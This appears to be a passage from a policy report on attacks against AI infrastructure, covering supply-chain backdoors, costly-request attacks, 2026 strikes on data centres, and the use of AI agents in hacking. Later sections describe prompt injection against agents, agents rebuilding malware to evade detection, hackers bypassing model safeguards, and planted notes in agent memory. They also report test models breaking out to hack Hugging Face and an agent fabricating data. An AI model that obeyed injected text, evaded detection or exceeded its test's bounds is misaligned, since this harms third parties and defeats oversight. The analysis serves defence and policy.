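| Microsoft site in Australia, 2023 | Chillers | 3 days (Schumacher and Ervin) |
| Gladstone scenario | Unnamed component, destroyed | 6 to 12 months, estimated (Harris and Harris) |

A large transformer could take even longer to replace. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a new power transformer at 128 weeks in 2025, or about two and a half years. An operator with a spare, or with enough money to take over somebody else's order, could recover much sooner.

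Later assessments agree that data centres are exposed, but they give no comparable estimate of cost or downtime. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that people were overlooking the systems that control cooling, fire suppression and doors. CISA had begun to study how data-centre failures might spread to other industries, but the work stopped during a partial government shutdown in 2026. Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft leaves power and cooling to a separate project.

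### Parts made by a rival

Many parts in American data centres come from China, including circuit boards, liquid-cooling equipment and the optical transceivers that carry data between machines. IAPS warns that this dependence creates a chokepoint as well as a risk of backdoors. For example, the Chinese government could delay replacement parts for a damaged site.

Delaying deliveries is much simpler. Harris and Harris expect waiting times for Chinese generators and transformers to "lengthen mysteriously" as the AI race intensifies. Demand already causes long waits, so a buyer would struggle to tell deliberate obstruction from an ordinary backlog. China has also used its control of supplies openly, restricting rare earth exports during its 2025 trade dispute with the United States.

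The evidence for hidden switches is weaker. Harris and Harris state as fact that Chinese-made transformers have contained backdoor electronics, but they link only to a story by CBN, a Christian broadcaster. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that US officials had seized a Chinese-made transformer and sent it to a national laboratory, but the government has not published what the laboratory found. Lee likewise treats a 2018 attack on the server maker Supermicro as established. The claim comes from a Bloomberg report that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to the company's circuit boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

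Solar power offers a better-documented example. In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid. It also reported that someone in China had remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, apparently during a commercial dispute between two suppliers. There is no sign that the Chinese government ordered the shutdown or that a data centre lost power.

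China has similar worries about American chips. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful AI chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator said American experts had revealed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or "kill switches", and argued that building them in would help hackers and damage trust in American technology.

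The dispute followed proposals in Congress to require location checks on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips, mainly to catch smugglers. In one method, a server in a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slower reply is weaker evidence of the chip's location, because the delay may come from the network.

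A location check doesn't turn a chip off, but Representative Bill Foster, who supported tracking, told Reuters that he also wanted chips blocked from starting if they weren't properly licensed, which would amount to an off-switch. Nvidia later built optional software that can report a chip's location, according to Reuters. China's fear has some basis in what American politicians have proposed, but nobody has published evidence that the H20 or any other Nvidia chip contains a hidden off-switch.

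The off-switches that certainly exist are the ordinary ones that operators use, such as baseboard management controllers. Harris and Harris report that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of the chips for these controllers. They assume that China is trying to infiltrate the company but cite no case. An accidental flaw in such a common part could be as useful to an attacker as a planted one. Guo and Tomlinson note that researchers have found several flaws in these controllers, some of which allow full remote access.

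### Requests that are expensive to answer

An attacker can also slow down an AI service without breaking into anything. The attack on DeepSeek in January 2025 flooded it with traffic, but fewer requests can have the same effect if each one takes a lot of computation to answer. A question that makes a model write 50,000 tokens needs roughly 100 times as much generation as one it answers in 500. Guo and Tomlinson list such requests among the threats to AI data centres.

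Researchers have slowed AI systems in experiments by giving them text that takes unusually long to process. *Sponge Examples* (2020), by Shumailov and colleagues, used such text to raise the response time of Microsoft's translation service from about a millisecond to six seconds. *OverThink* (2025), by Kumar and colleagues, hid decoy puzzles in material that a model would read while answering somebody else's question. The model worked through the puzzles too and, in one test, took up to 46 times as long to answer. In a real attack of this kind, the user or the developer would pay for the extra computing.

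An attacker who sent the requests directly would usually have to pay for them. Suppose that a service can produce 10 million tokens a second and charges $10 per million. Using all of that capacity would cost $100 a second, or about $8.6 million a day. A government could afford that for a while, but the money would go to its rival, and the developer could limit each account once it noticed the attack. Free or stolen accounts would make the attack cheaper. The developer could also cap the length of answers, though this would make the service less useful to customers with difficult questions. A training run on separate machines would continue unaffected.

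## How long would an attack set a rival back, and how do cyberattacks compare with bombs?

An attack on one data centre could set its owner back anywhere from a few hours to more than six months, depending on what breaks and whether the owner has backups and spare machines elsewhere. Setting back a whole country would take a much larger attack. In one quantitative model, even strikes on dozens of sites would delay AI development by only about one to five years. Cyberattacks are easier to deny than bombs and less likely to start a war, but they usually do less lasting damage.

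The best evidence on recovery comes from two wars in 2026, in which Iran, Russia and Ukraine struck data centres with drones or missiles. Most of the sites ran ordinary cloud services, though some also trained AI models.

### Amazon's losses in the Gulf

In early March 2026, during the first days of the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged another in Bahrain. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it attacked because of Amazon's support for the US military. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage.

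Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, groups of data centres that are separate enough for one to survive an accident in another. In September, Amazon told customers that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. The damage in Bahrain affected several zones, more than Amazon had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). A customer whose only copies were in two Bahraini zones could therefore have lost both.

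Amazon was still replacing equipment six months after the strikes and gave no date for finishing. Most customers had resumed work much sooner in other regions, using backups or data that they could still copy.

Iran has since threatened to do it again. In October, Mohsen Rezaei, head of its Supreme National Security Council, warned of attacks on the region's cables, data centres and AI facilities if heavy fighting resumed (Fortune, *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities*, 2026). In November, he threatened the data centres that US companies are building in the Middle East and predicted a financial crisis worse than that of 1929 (i24NEWS, *Iran threatens to target US companies' data centers if war resumes*, 2026). *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) calls the prediction unsubstantiated. The United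 States will probably have about half of the global data-centre market by 2030, so its AI industry doesn't depend on the Gulf.

The danger may still change what gets built. Iran has threatened Stargate UAE by name, an AI campus originally planned to cover ten square miles. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes that this plan is reportedly under review and that insurance in the region has become more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres.

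### Russia and Ukraine trade strikes

Russian strikes damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres in late September 2026, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). Moscow claimed that the Ukrainian armed forces were using them. The effects depended heavily on what backup each company had elsewhere. On 25 September, Russia damaged a Datagroup data centre in Kyiv, but the company kept all its services running from backup sites. The next day, a strike forced a Cosmonova data centre to shut down and interrupted several television channels (*Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’*, Meduza, 2026).

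The strikes continued in October. The Russian state news agency Sputnik counted five data centres hit that month, based on Russian defence ministry reports (*Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026)). On 19 October, a ballistic missile destroyed all the equipment in a Datagroup data centre, and the company said it could not restore the site (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026)).

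Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. On 8, 9 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the company's six data centres, in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. Later that month they hit sites belonging to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and the social network VKontakte. President Volodymyr Zelensky acknowledged the campaign, telling reporters, "We always respond in kind."

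Together, the three Yandex sites had a capacity of about 115 megawatts, roughly a ninth that of Amazon's largest AI site in Indiana. But they housed all three supercomputers on which Yandex trains its AI models. These use Nvidia A100s, American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace because of export restrictions.

Early reports suggested that Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centres were a severe setback for Russian AI. Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought that all three of Yandex's supercomputers were probably badly damaged. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, so smoke from the fires could have coated the circuit boards in soot, which conducts electricity and causes short circuits. The specialists expected cleaning to take months and replacing the chips to take years.

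On 26 October, however, Yandex announced that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has an interest in reassuring investors, and nobody outside the company has confirmed its account. The supercomputers were still offline then, so the strikes had interrupted their work for at least two weeks. If the company is right, the strikes set Russian AI back somewhat but did not destroy its scarcest chips.

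Yandex had restored the key functions of all its other services by 29 October, three weeks after the first strike, the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti reported. But replacement equipment for the damaged data centres could take up to six months to arrive, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

Yandex could not recover 2.84 per cent of the data its cloud customers had stored, perhaps 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who used Yandex's backup tools lost no data.

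### Copies and spare machines

A company that has backed up its data still needs working servers to use it on. Yandex had rehearsed losing one data centre but was unprepared to lose three in four days, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press story. It had to arrange for three competing cloud companies to take some of its customers. Ukraine had limited its own losses by keeping critical data on servers in allied European countries. Russia requires companies to store data inside the country, which leaves more of it within range of Ukrainian drones.

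AI developers can protect their finished models fairly cheaply. A leading model's weights take up only terabytes, so a developer can keep copies of its checkpoints in several countries, though each copy gives thieves another target. Spare chips are much more expensive. Suppose a training run has 60 days left when the data centre burns down. If the developer has a recent checkpoint and another cluster half as fast, the rest of the run will take about 120 days. If it has a checkpoint but no second cluster, the run stops until it can rent or rebuild one.

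A missile that hits one data centre doesn't damage a backup on another continent, but an intruder with an administrator's account might be able to delete both the original data and the backup. Backups protect against hackers only if the same account can't reach them, or if nobody can alter them once they exist.

### Slowing down a whole country

We can't learn from either war what would happen if someone attacked the AI industry of the United States or China. The quantitative model mentioned above estimates how much destroying chips would delay either country's progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people at almost everything.

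The model starts from an assumed amount of "effective computing" needed to train such an AI:

effective computing = physical computing × algorithmic efficiency

The forecasting model combines the number of chips each country is expected to have with an estimate of how quickly algorithms improve. If researchers find a method that halves the calculations needed to train an AI system, the same chips can train twice as many. Algorithms improve faster when researchers have more computing power for experiments, so destroying chips slows algorithmic progress as well as reducing the computing power available for training. The delay is how much later a country reaches the target with the strikes than it would have without them.

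In the model, China starts with about 14 per cent of the world's AI computing and falls to 9 per cent by the date of the strike, on the assumption that the United States will have partly closed off imports, smuggling and remote access to chips abroad. The model then tests attacks of increasing severity. The most important makers of new chips are TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that supplies most US chip designers, and SMIC, its main Chinese counterpart.

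| Attack | What the attacker destroys | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres only | 50 to 90% of existing chips, once | Very little delay |
| Chip factories only | TSMC's and SMIC's production | Peak delay nearly ten times longer, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Both together | Existing chips and factories | Slightly longer peak delay, and late attacks still work |
| Sustained campaign | 90% of existing chips, then 90% of new ones each month, as well as factories | Much longer delay |

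Destroying 90 per cent of a country's chips would achieve little because the industry is growing so fast that most of the chips it will use don't exist yet. As a simplified example, suppose that a country has 100 units of computing and doubles its total every year, and that after the attack its factories and suppliers deliver as many new chips as they would have without it.

| Time after attack | Without attack | With attack | How far behind |
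|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 100 | 10 | 3.3 years |
| 1 year | 200 | 110 | 10 months |
| 2 years | 400 | 310 | 4 months |
| 3 years | 800 | 710 | 2 months |

The country never recovers the 90 units it loses, but they matter less as its total grows. The table leaves out the research the country could have done with the lost chips, so the real delay would be longer. Destroying the factories does more harm because it cuts off new deliveries.

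The scenarios suggest that an attack would delay a rival by roughly one to five years. In these scenarios, no attack during the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of more than three years. By then, most of the necessary chips are already installed, so destroying factories no longer helps much.

### How the victim could make up the loss

A country's chips normally belong to many companies, which use them for many things. After an attack, the government could seize the surviving chips and give them to the leading AI developer. The model assumes that the developer gets 90 per cent of both the surviving chips and all new ones, stops serving customers, and uses all its chips for research. In the model, this almost cancels out the effect of the combined attack on data centres and factories.

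A weaker attack could backfire. Suppose the leading developer has 20 per cent of the country's chips and an attacker destroys half of the total. If the government then gives the developer 90 per cent of the surviving chips, the developer will have 45 per cent of the original total, more than twice what it had before. The attacker would have to destroy about 78 per cent of the country's chips to leave the developer no better off. The rest of the economy would suffer badly, because other companies would lose chips to both the attack and the government.

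The most important assumption behind these results is that the victim keeps building as fast as it had planned, whatever the cost. Evidence from the Gulf is mixed. The UAE is reconsidering its plans, but Amazon is replacing its equipment and has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure. If investors withdrew and governments did not replace their money, an attack would cause a longer delay.

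The model also assumes that AI will greatly speed up AI research, so that better algorithms soon make up for missing chips. If they don't, the victim will need more chips to reach the target and the same attack will set it back further. The model doesn't cover attacks on anything other than computing, such as researchers or the software they use.

The model assumes that the attacker can hit its targets, which would be very difficult against a nuclear power. A serious attack would involve several dozen sites, each of which might have several buildings to destroy. China would find this harder than the United States because it would have more targets and is less able to strike at long range. China would also hurt itself by destroying TSMC's factories, because Chinese developers depend heavily on Nvidia chips that TSMC makes.

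### Cyberattacks and bombs compared

Physical attacks can be cheap for a neighbour. ABC News notes that a drone with a fairly light explosive load can do lasting damage to a data centre, and Russia did not have enough air defences to cover its large territory. A state across an ocean would need long-range missiles or agents nearby. Hackers can work from anywhere, but they may spend months getting into a network and learning how it works. Nobody has published a reliable cost estimate for either kind of attack on a large AI site, since Gladstone's $20,000 figure concerns a single component.

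Bombs usually do longer-lasting damage than cyberattacks. Russia's 2015 cyberattack on the Ukrainian grid cut power for up to six hours, whereas Amazon's Gulf sites were still out of action six months after they were bombed. A cyberattack that destroyed a generator or a large transformer could do damage that takes as long to repair, but such attacks are rare.

Cyberattacks are easier to deny than bombings. Iran and Ukraine both admitted to striking data centres, and witnesses could see the smoke. When hackers disabled the refrigeration systems of hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026, France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran rejected the accusation. In July, US intelligence agencies made a preliminary assessment that Iran was probably behind an attack on more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to i24NEWS. Both attacks affected the kind of equipment that data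 centres also use.

The victims' responses differed too. France summoned the Iranian ambassador, promised to push for European sanctions and said it might respond with cyber measures of its own. Ukraine responded within about two weeks to the Russian strikes by bombing data centres. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much the choice of weapon mattered. A cyberattack that killed people or crippled an AI industry might well provoke a military response.

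### Why hackers may get only one chance

If hackers use a zero-day to shut down a data centre, investigators may recover the malware, identify the flaw it exploited and tell the product's maker, who can release a fix. The fix protects every customer who installs it from that attack, including those the hackers had not yet attacked. A state that decides to use a zero-day therefore has reason to hit as many targets as possible at once.

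The flaw can remain useful for a while if customers are slow to install the fix, as they often are with building equipment. Hackers who log in with stolen passwords don't need a zero-day. A saboteur who corrupts a system instead of disrupting it can also keep using the same flaw as long as the sabotage goes undiscovered. Still, a few obvious attacks would probably lead AI companies to isolate their training clusters and check their staff more carefully, making every later attack harder.

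Drone attacks are easier to repeat than cyberattacks. Ukraine hit five Russian data centres in 11 days, and knowing how the first attack worked didn't protect the others. Defenders can add air defences or move data centres underground, but this takes much longer than installing a software fix.

### Delay, doubt and denial

Even a short delay from a cyberattack could matter if it were well timed. A state that shut down a rival's main cluster for two weeks might stop it from finishing an AI system before a crisis or a negotiation. To match the years of delay in the model, hackers would have to keep most of a country's AI chips idle for months, which nobody has come close to demonstrating. They would have to do this at many companies with different networks and equipment while the victims tried to lock them out.

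Cyberattacks have a clearer advantage over bombs in making a rival distrust its own systems. A company that finds an implant in its training cluster may have to check every model it has trained since the break-in and retrain those it can't clear. This could take far longer than fixing the errors the implant caused, and it might be necessary even if the implant had never been used. Bombs can frighten investors and insurers, but they give engineers no reason to doubt the answers of a model that survives.

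To hold a rival back permanently, an attacker would have to keep destroying chips and the factories that make them for as long as the victim kept rebuilding. That would mean a long war, and even in the model's sustained campaign the victim eventually succeeds. Cyberattacks could support such a war, for example by disabling air defences or slowing repairs, but there is no evidence that they could replace it.

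## What changes when AI agents do the attacking and defending?

AI agents can now carry out most of a break-in, while people choose the targets and approve the important steps. A few hackers can therefore attack hundreds of organisations within days, usually with methods that defenders already know. Agents also give intruders a new way in, because someone who can get an agent to read their text may be able to give it orders. Nobody has publicly documented a case in which one state's agents installed an implant in another state's agents.

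### The steps of a break-in

An intruder usually has to find a weak point, get in, collect passwords, spread to other machines, take or damage something, and keep access. Skilled people used to spend hours or days on each step.

One of the most detailed accounts of AI agents carrying out cyber operations is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026. It describes how a Russian espionage group used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic's evidence fits earlier reports on Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian group.

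| Step | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Finding weak points | Identified email and remote-access systems, and drew up lists of people to deceive |
| Getting in | Set up and ran fake sign-in campaigns, and watched for victims who fell for them |
| Spreading | Ran commands on victims' machines, collected passwords and moved through networks under human direction |
| Taking data | Extracted and sorted hundreds of gigabytes |
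| Keeping access | Registered the hackers' own devices in victims' accounts, and rebuilt malware that security software had detected |

The biggest problem for defenders is that agents can rebuild malware once it has been detected. A new detection normally slows an attacker down, because someone has to rewrite the malware. This group's agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if they did, kept changing it until it went undetected. Anthropic argues that this shifts the work back to defenders, at least in theory.

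The group stole AI technology, among other things. It took the development software for a military drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built.

Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The most dangerous users were distinguished by their ability to organise agents rather than by their technical skill.

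### The 2025 campaign and its doubters

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first known campaign carried out largely by an AI agent. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work.

The hackers had written software around Claude Code that let it use hacking tools and work through an attack in stages, and that helped them get past Anthropic's safeguards. The hackers chose the targets, reviewed what Claude found and approved further actions. The percentage therefore overstates Claude's independence, because approving an attack takes much less work than carrying it out.

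IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* lists other reasons for caution. Outsiders do not know how much damage the campaign did. It exploited ordinary weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. Claude also exaggerated some findings and made up data, so the hackers could not simply trust its reports. Huang, in a newsletter about AI agents, points out that the only public technical details are those Anthropic chose to release. Outsiders therefore cannot check the company's figure of 80 to 90 per cent.

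Later reports make the account more believable, because other companies have since found hackers working in a similar way with other models.

### Two hundred targets in eleven days

In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike reported that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had used ARTEX, a free program that directs teams of AI agents. ARTEX was designed for penetration testing, in which companies pay experts to try to break into their systems. According to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), the group ran ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model.

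Starting on 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, or about 18 a day. CrowdStrike could see much of this because the computer controlling the agents sometimes exposed its files, including transcripts of the agents' work. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes one person directing a hierarchy of agents that shared information and changed approach when blocked. In one intrusion, the agents used 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost $1,400, which is very little for a state.

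*China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the hackers compromised 140 targets. But according to *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (The Hacker News, 2026), CrowdStrike confirmed that they did anything after getting in at only nine targets. The lower figure is the safer estimate of how many break-ins were serious.

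Those break-ins included extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). One set of attacks targeted 19 US organisations, some in the semiconductor and nuclear industries. Bot Mutiny notes that no government or victim had confirmed CrowdStrike's findings.

Google has published similar reports. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a different group with ties to China got deep inside one organisation's systems in only about 15 minutes. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes agents that broke into a cloud system, then planned and carried out a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours. In November, Google described an agent that wrote and launched exploits (code that takes advantage of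 a flaw) with no human involvement (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Fixes were already available for the flaws it used, so organisations that had installed them were safe from that attack.

### Fewer people, more flaws

States have often run short of skilled hackers. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion. Russia had used up what it had prepared. Agents could keep a campaign going for longer. They would be especially useful to a state that wanted to attack many AI companies at once, each with its own network.

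Agents may also make zero-days less scarce. Anthropic's September report describes a group of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, who set up agents to search for flaws around the clock. The agents examined the built-in software of network equipment, guessed where it might be weak, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in a lab. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. If most were real, a state with similar agents would have less reason to save its zero-days for one large attack.

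It is unclear how closely this group was tied to the Chinese state. It collected material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence and scanned foreign government networks. But two of its members were undergraduates, and all of its hands-on break-ins targeted victims in China.

Stolen passwords and outdated software account for most of the break-ins in Anthropic's report. But one French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and took over at least four sites. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, therefore slightly overstates the case in reporting that none of the break-ins used a novel technique.

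### Running AI at the victim's expense

Anthropic caught these hackers because their requests passed through its servers. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) describes China-linked hackers who avoided that by running AI inside cloud accounts they had broken into. The victims supplied the computing power, and outside companies had less chance to see what the AI was doing.

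SecurityBrief US describes another of Google's cases, in which an intruder got into a company's cloud account with an access token that someone had accidentally exposed online. The intruder then switched on the cloud provider's AI services and asked for a larger allowance of graphics chips.

Other hackers steal API keys, the passwords that let a program use a paid AI service. According to Anthropic, a thief can resell the key, get free computing, and make their activity appear to come from the key's rightful owner. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

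An AI developer would be an attractive target because it has so many chips. An intruder who used a small share of them could run a large team of agents from inside the developer's own network. The developer might notice only that its other work had slowed slightly.

### How an agent becomes a way in

A useful agent often reads material written by strangers, such as emails, web pages and other people's code. It may also hold passwords or API keys and be able to run programs. A language model receives its user's instructions and this outside material as one stream of text, and can't always distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. An attacker who hides instructions in that material may therefore be able to make the agent misuse its access. This attack, called prompt injection, doesn't require a conventional software flaw.

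Criminals have already used malicious instructions to attack automated systems in the AI industry. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking hacker who used to rob hotel-booking and financial companies, then targeted a company that supplies AI services. The company ran automated tests in a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to contain any damage. The hacker inserted instructions that caused the sandbox to expose the credentials it held, including API keys for several AI providers.

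The hacker then switched to the stolen keys to keep attacking the same company and others. A follow-up campaign attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, with small changes for each. The stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says that every attempt failed and that the hacker never got into its systems.

An attacker can also tamper with the tools an agent uses. Criminals had already put malicious code in the LiteLLM library, and Anthropic reports that several hackers have used prompt injection against services built on it to steal those services' keys. Another group sold what it called cheap access to Claude, but customers got a different model and software that stole their login details.

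How much harm a hijacked agent can do depends on its permissions. An agent that only summarises web pages might give a misleading summary, while one that manages a training cluster might be able to change a setting, delete checkpoints or approve someone else's code, all through an account authorised to do so.

### Implants in a rival's agents

An ordinary implant often has to contact its controller for orders, and defenders can look for that traffic. Just Security describes "agentic implants", small AI models that an intruder could leave on a victim's machine to make decisions locally. A spy could use one to read thousands of files and send back only the valuable ones, while a saboteur could have one wait for a particular training run and decide how to damage it. Google has found early malware in which a model examines the infected machine and writes commands to suit it.

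The victim might also be an agent. If two rival states both use agents to write software and defend their networks, one state's agents could hide instructions in a document that the other's agents will read, or tamper with a tool those agents use. To make the effect last, the attacking agents could alter the notes that a target agent keeps between sessions. The Changsha group's agents kept target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions in such notes. An agent that trusted its notes would follow a planted instruction every time it resumed work.

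Investigators would struggle to find such an implant. It could be a sentence of ordinary text, with no malware for a scanner to detect. The agent would use its own account, and engineers might mistake sabotage for an ordinary model error. Restoring an earlier version would help only if that version was clean. The French-speaking hacktivist had poisoned one victim's backups, apparently so that restoring them would bring the infection back.

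Attacking agents would be vulnerable too. They have to read files and web pages on the networks they enter, so a defender could plant false information or hidden instructions there. Vapor Panda's exposed controller shows that hackers don't always protect their agents well.

No public evidence shows that a state has done any of this to another state's agents. Google (2026) reported in February that it had seen no direct attacks on leading models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threat groups, which are skilled, usually state-backed groups that stay in a network for a long time. The attacks on 30 AI companies came later, but Anthropic attributes them to someone seeking money. As with corrupted training runs, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

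### Agents that need no supervision

In March 2026, IAPS published a report, summarised by Just Security, on what it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. Such an agent must be able to run by itself an operation that would now take tens of experienced hackers several months and cost at least $1 million. One such operation was the theft of millions of US government employees' security-clearance files from the Office of Personnel Management, discovered in 2015.

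Such a system would need to be good at breaking into well-defended networks. It would also need five abilities to keep itself running, and agents have already shown parts of each.

| Ability | Closest known example |
|---|---|
| Set up and run its own infrastructure | The Russian group's agents registered web addresses and configured servers |
| Coordinate many copies | Vapor Panda's agents shared information and worked in parallel |
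| Obtain money and computing power | The hacker in the sandbox case automatically switched to each victim's API keys |
| Avoid detection and shutdown | The Russian group's agents rebuilt malware that security software had caught |
| Adapt and improve | The Changsha group's agents revised their exploits until they worked |

People directed the agents in all these cases, and nobody has publicly shown one system with all five abilities working alone for months.

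The IAPS report estimated that such systems might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. It extrapolated from research suggesting that the length of tasks AI can handle was doubling about every seven months for software and every eight for cyber operations. The estimate is sensitive to the doubling rate. If an agent can do tasks that take a person eight hours, then after six doublings it could do tasks that take a person 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Six doublings would take four years at eight months each, but two years at four months each.

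IAPS itself calls this a naive extrapolation, and lab tests may not predict success against real networks. Progress on tests has sometimes been sudden, though. According to Just Security, the best models scored almost zero on expert-level hacking problems until mid-2025, but 60 per cent by late autumn.

IAPS also worries that operators could lose control of their agents. An agent might pursue its goal in an unintended way, an enemy might subvert it, or many agents might interact in ways nobody predicted. An agent built to survive an enemy's defences would also be hard for its own side to switch off. IAPS considers loss of control unlikely with early systems, because a runaway agent would have to find computing power and resist several parties trying to stop it. But it could still cause a crisis before it was stopped, for instance by spreading into a nuclear command system.

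The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 was a milder case. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models found a connection to the internet, combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws, and broke into Hugging Face to complete their test. The models were pursuing the goal they had been given, which is very different from surviving on their own. But they attacked a real company that nobody had chosen as a target. If a state's agent did the same during a covert operation, the victim would probably assume the state had intended the attack.

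### An AI playing China

A war game in July 2026 tested how an AI might plan such a campaign. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, built an agent called Red Kraken from Chinese military doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. The agent played China against members of two US House committees, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*.

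The game began with a crisis over Taiwan in the summer of 2027. China wanted to delay American forces on their way to the Pacific. Each side had a limited number of tokens to spread across ten areas. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI or information, such as the software that plans deliveries. A side won an area if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

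1. The US team divided its tokens between traditional infrastructure and AI. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days.
2. The US team protected the main transport sites. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with the logistics software and IT companies that the military relies on.
3. The US team continued to defend a wide range of areas. Red Kraken turned to undefended AI systems that forecast demand and schedule cargo, and tried to corrupt their data.

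By the third move, Red Kraken had shifted from disrupting systems to corrupting them. Its targets included training data, the information fed to models and the steps at which people approve decisions. If this had worked, the ports would have stayed open while supplies went to the wrong places.

The game is weak evidence of what China would do. The rules rewarded attacks on undefended areas, so any competent player might have made the same choice, and CSIS describes only one game of three moves. The agent also learned partly from CSIS's studies of cyber strategy. The more useful finding is that the agent adapted quickly to gaps in the defence. A state attacking AI infrastructure could do the same, for example by switching from a well-guarded developer to the utility that supplies its water.

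### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use AI to find flaws too, and they have some advantages. A company can examine its own source code and test its systems openly, while an intruder has to stay hidden. AI developers can also give defenders access to their strongest models first. None of the hackers in Anthropic's September report used the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, for cyberattacks. But the defenders' lead lasts only until open models catch up, because safeguards on Claude don't stop anyone from using DeepSeek, whose weights are free to download.

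Some evidence suggests that this lead can be useful. Google uses an agent called Big Sleep to find flaws and a system called CodeMender to fix them. In May 2026, Google reported that it had discovered a zero-day exploit that it believed had been written with the help of AI. Google said that a hacker had planned to use the exploit in a large attack, and that finding it early may have prevented the attack.

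Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports the security firm VulnCheck's count of entries in Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the people responsible for the software, so about 4 per cent of the total had a confirmed fix. The true share may be higher if some fixes have not yet been added to the list.

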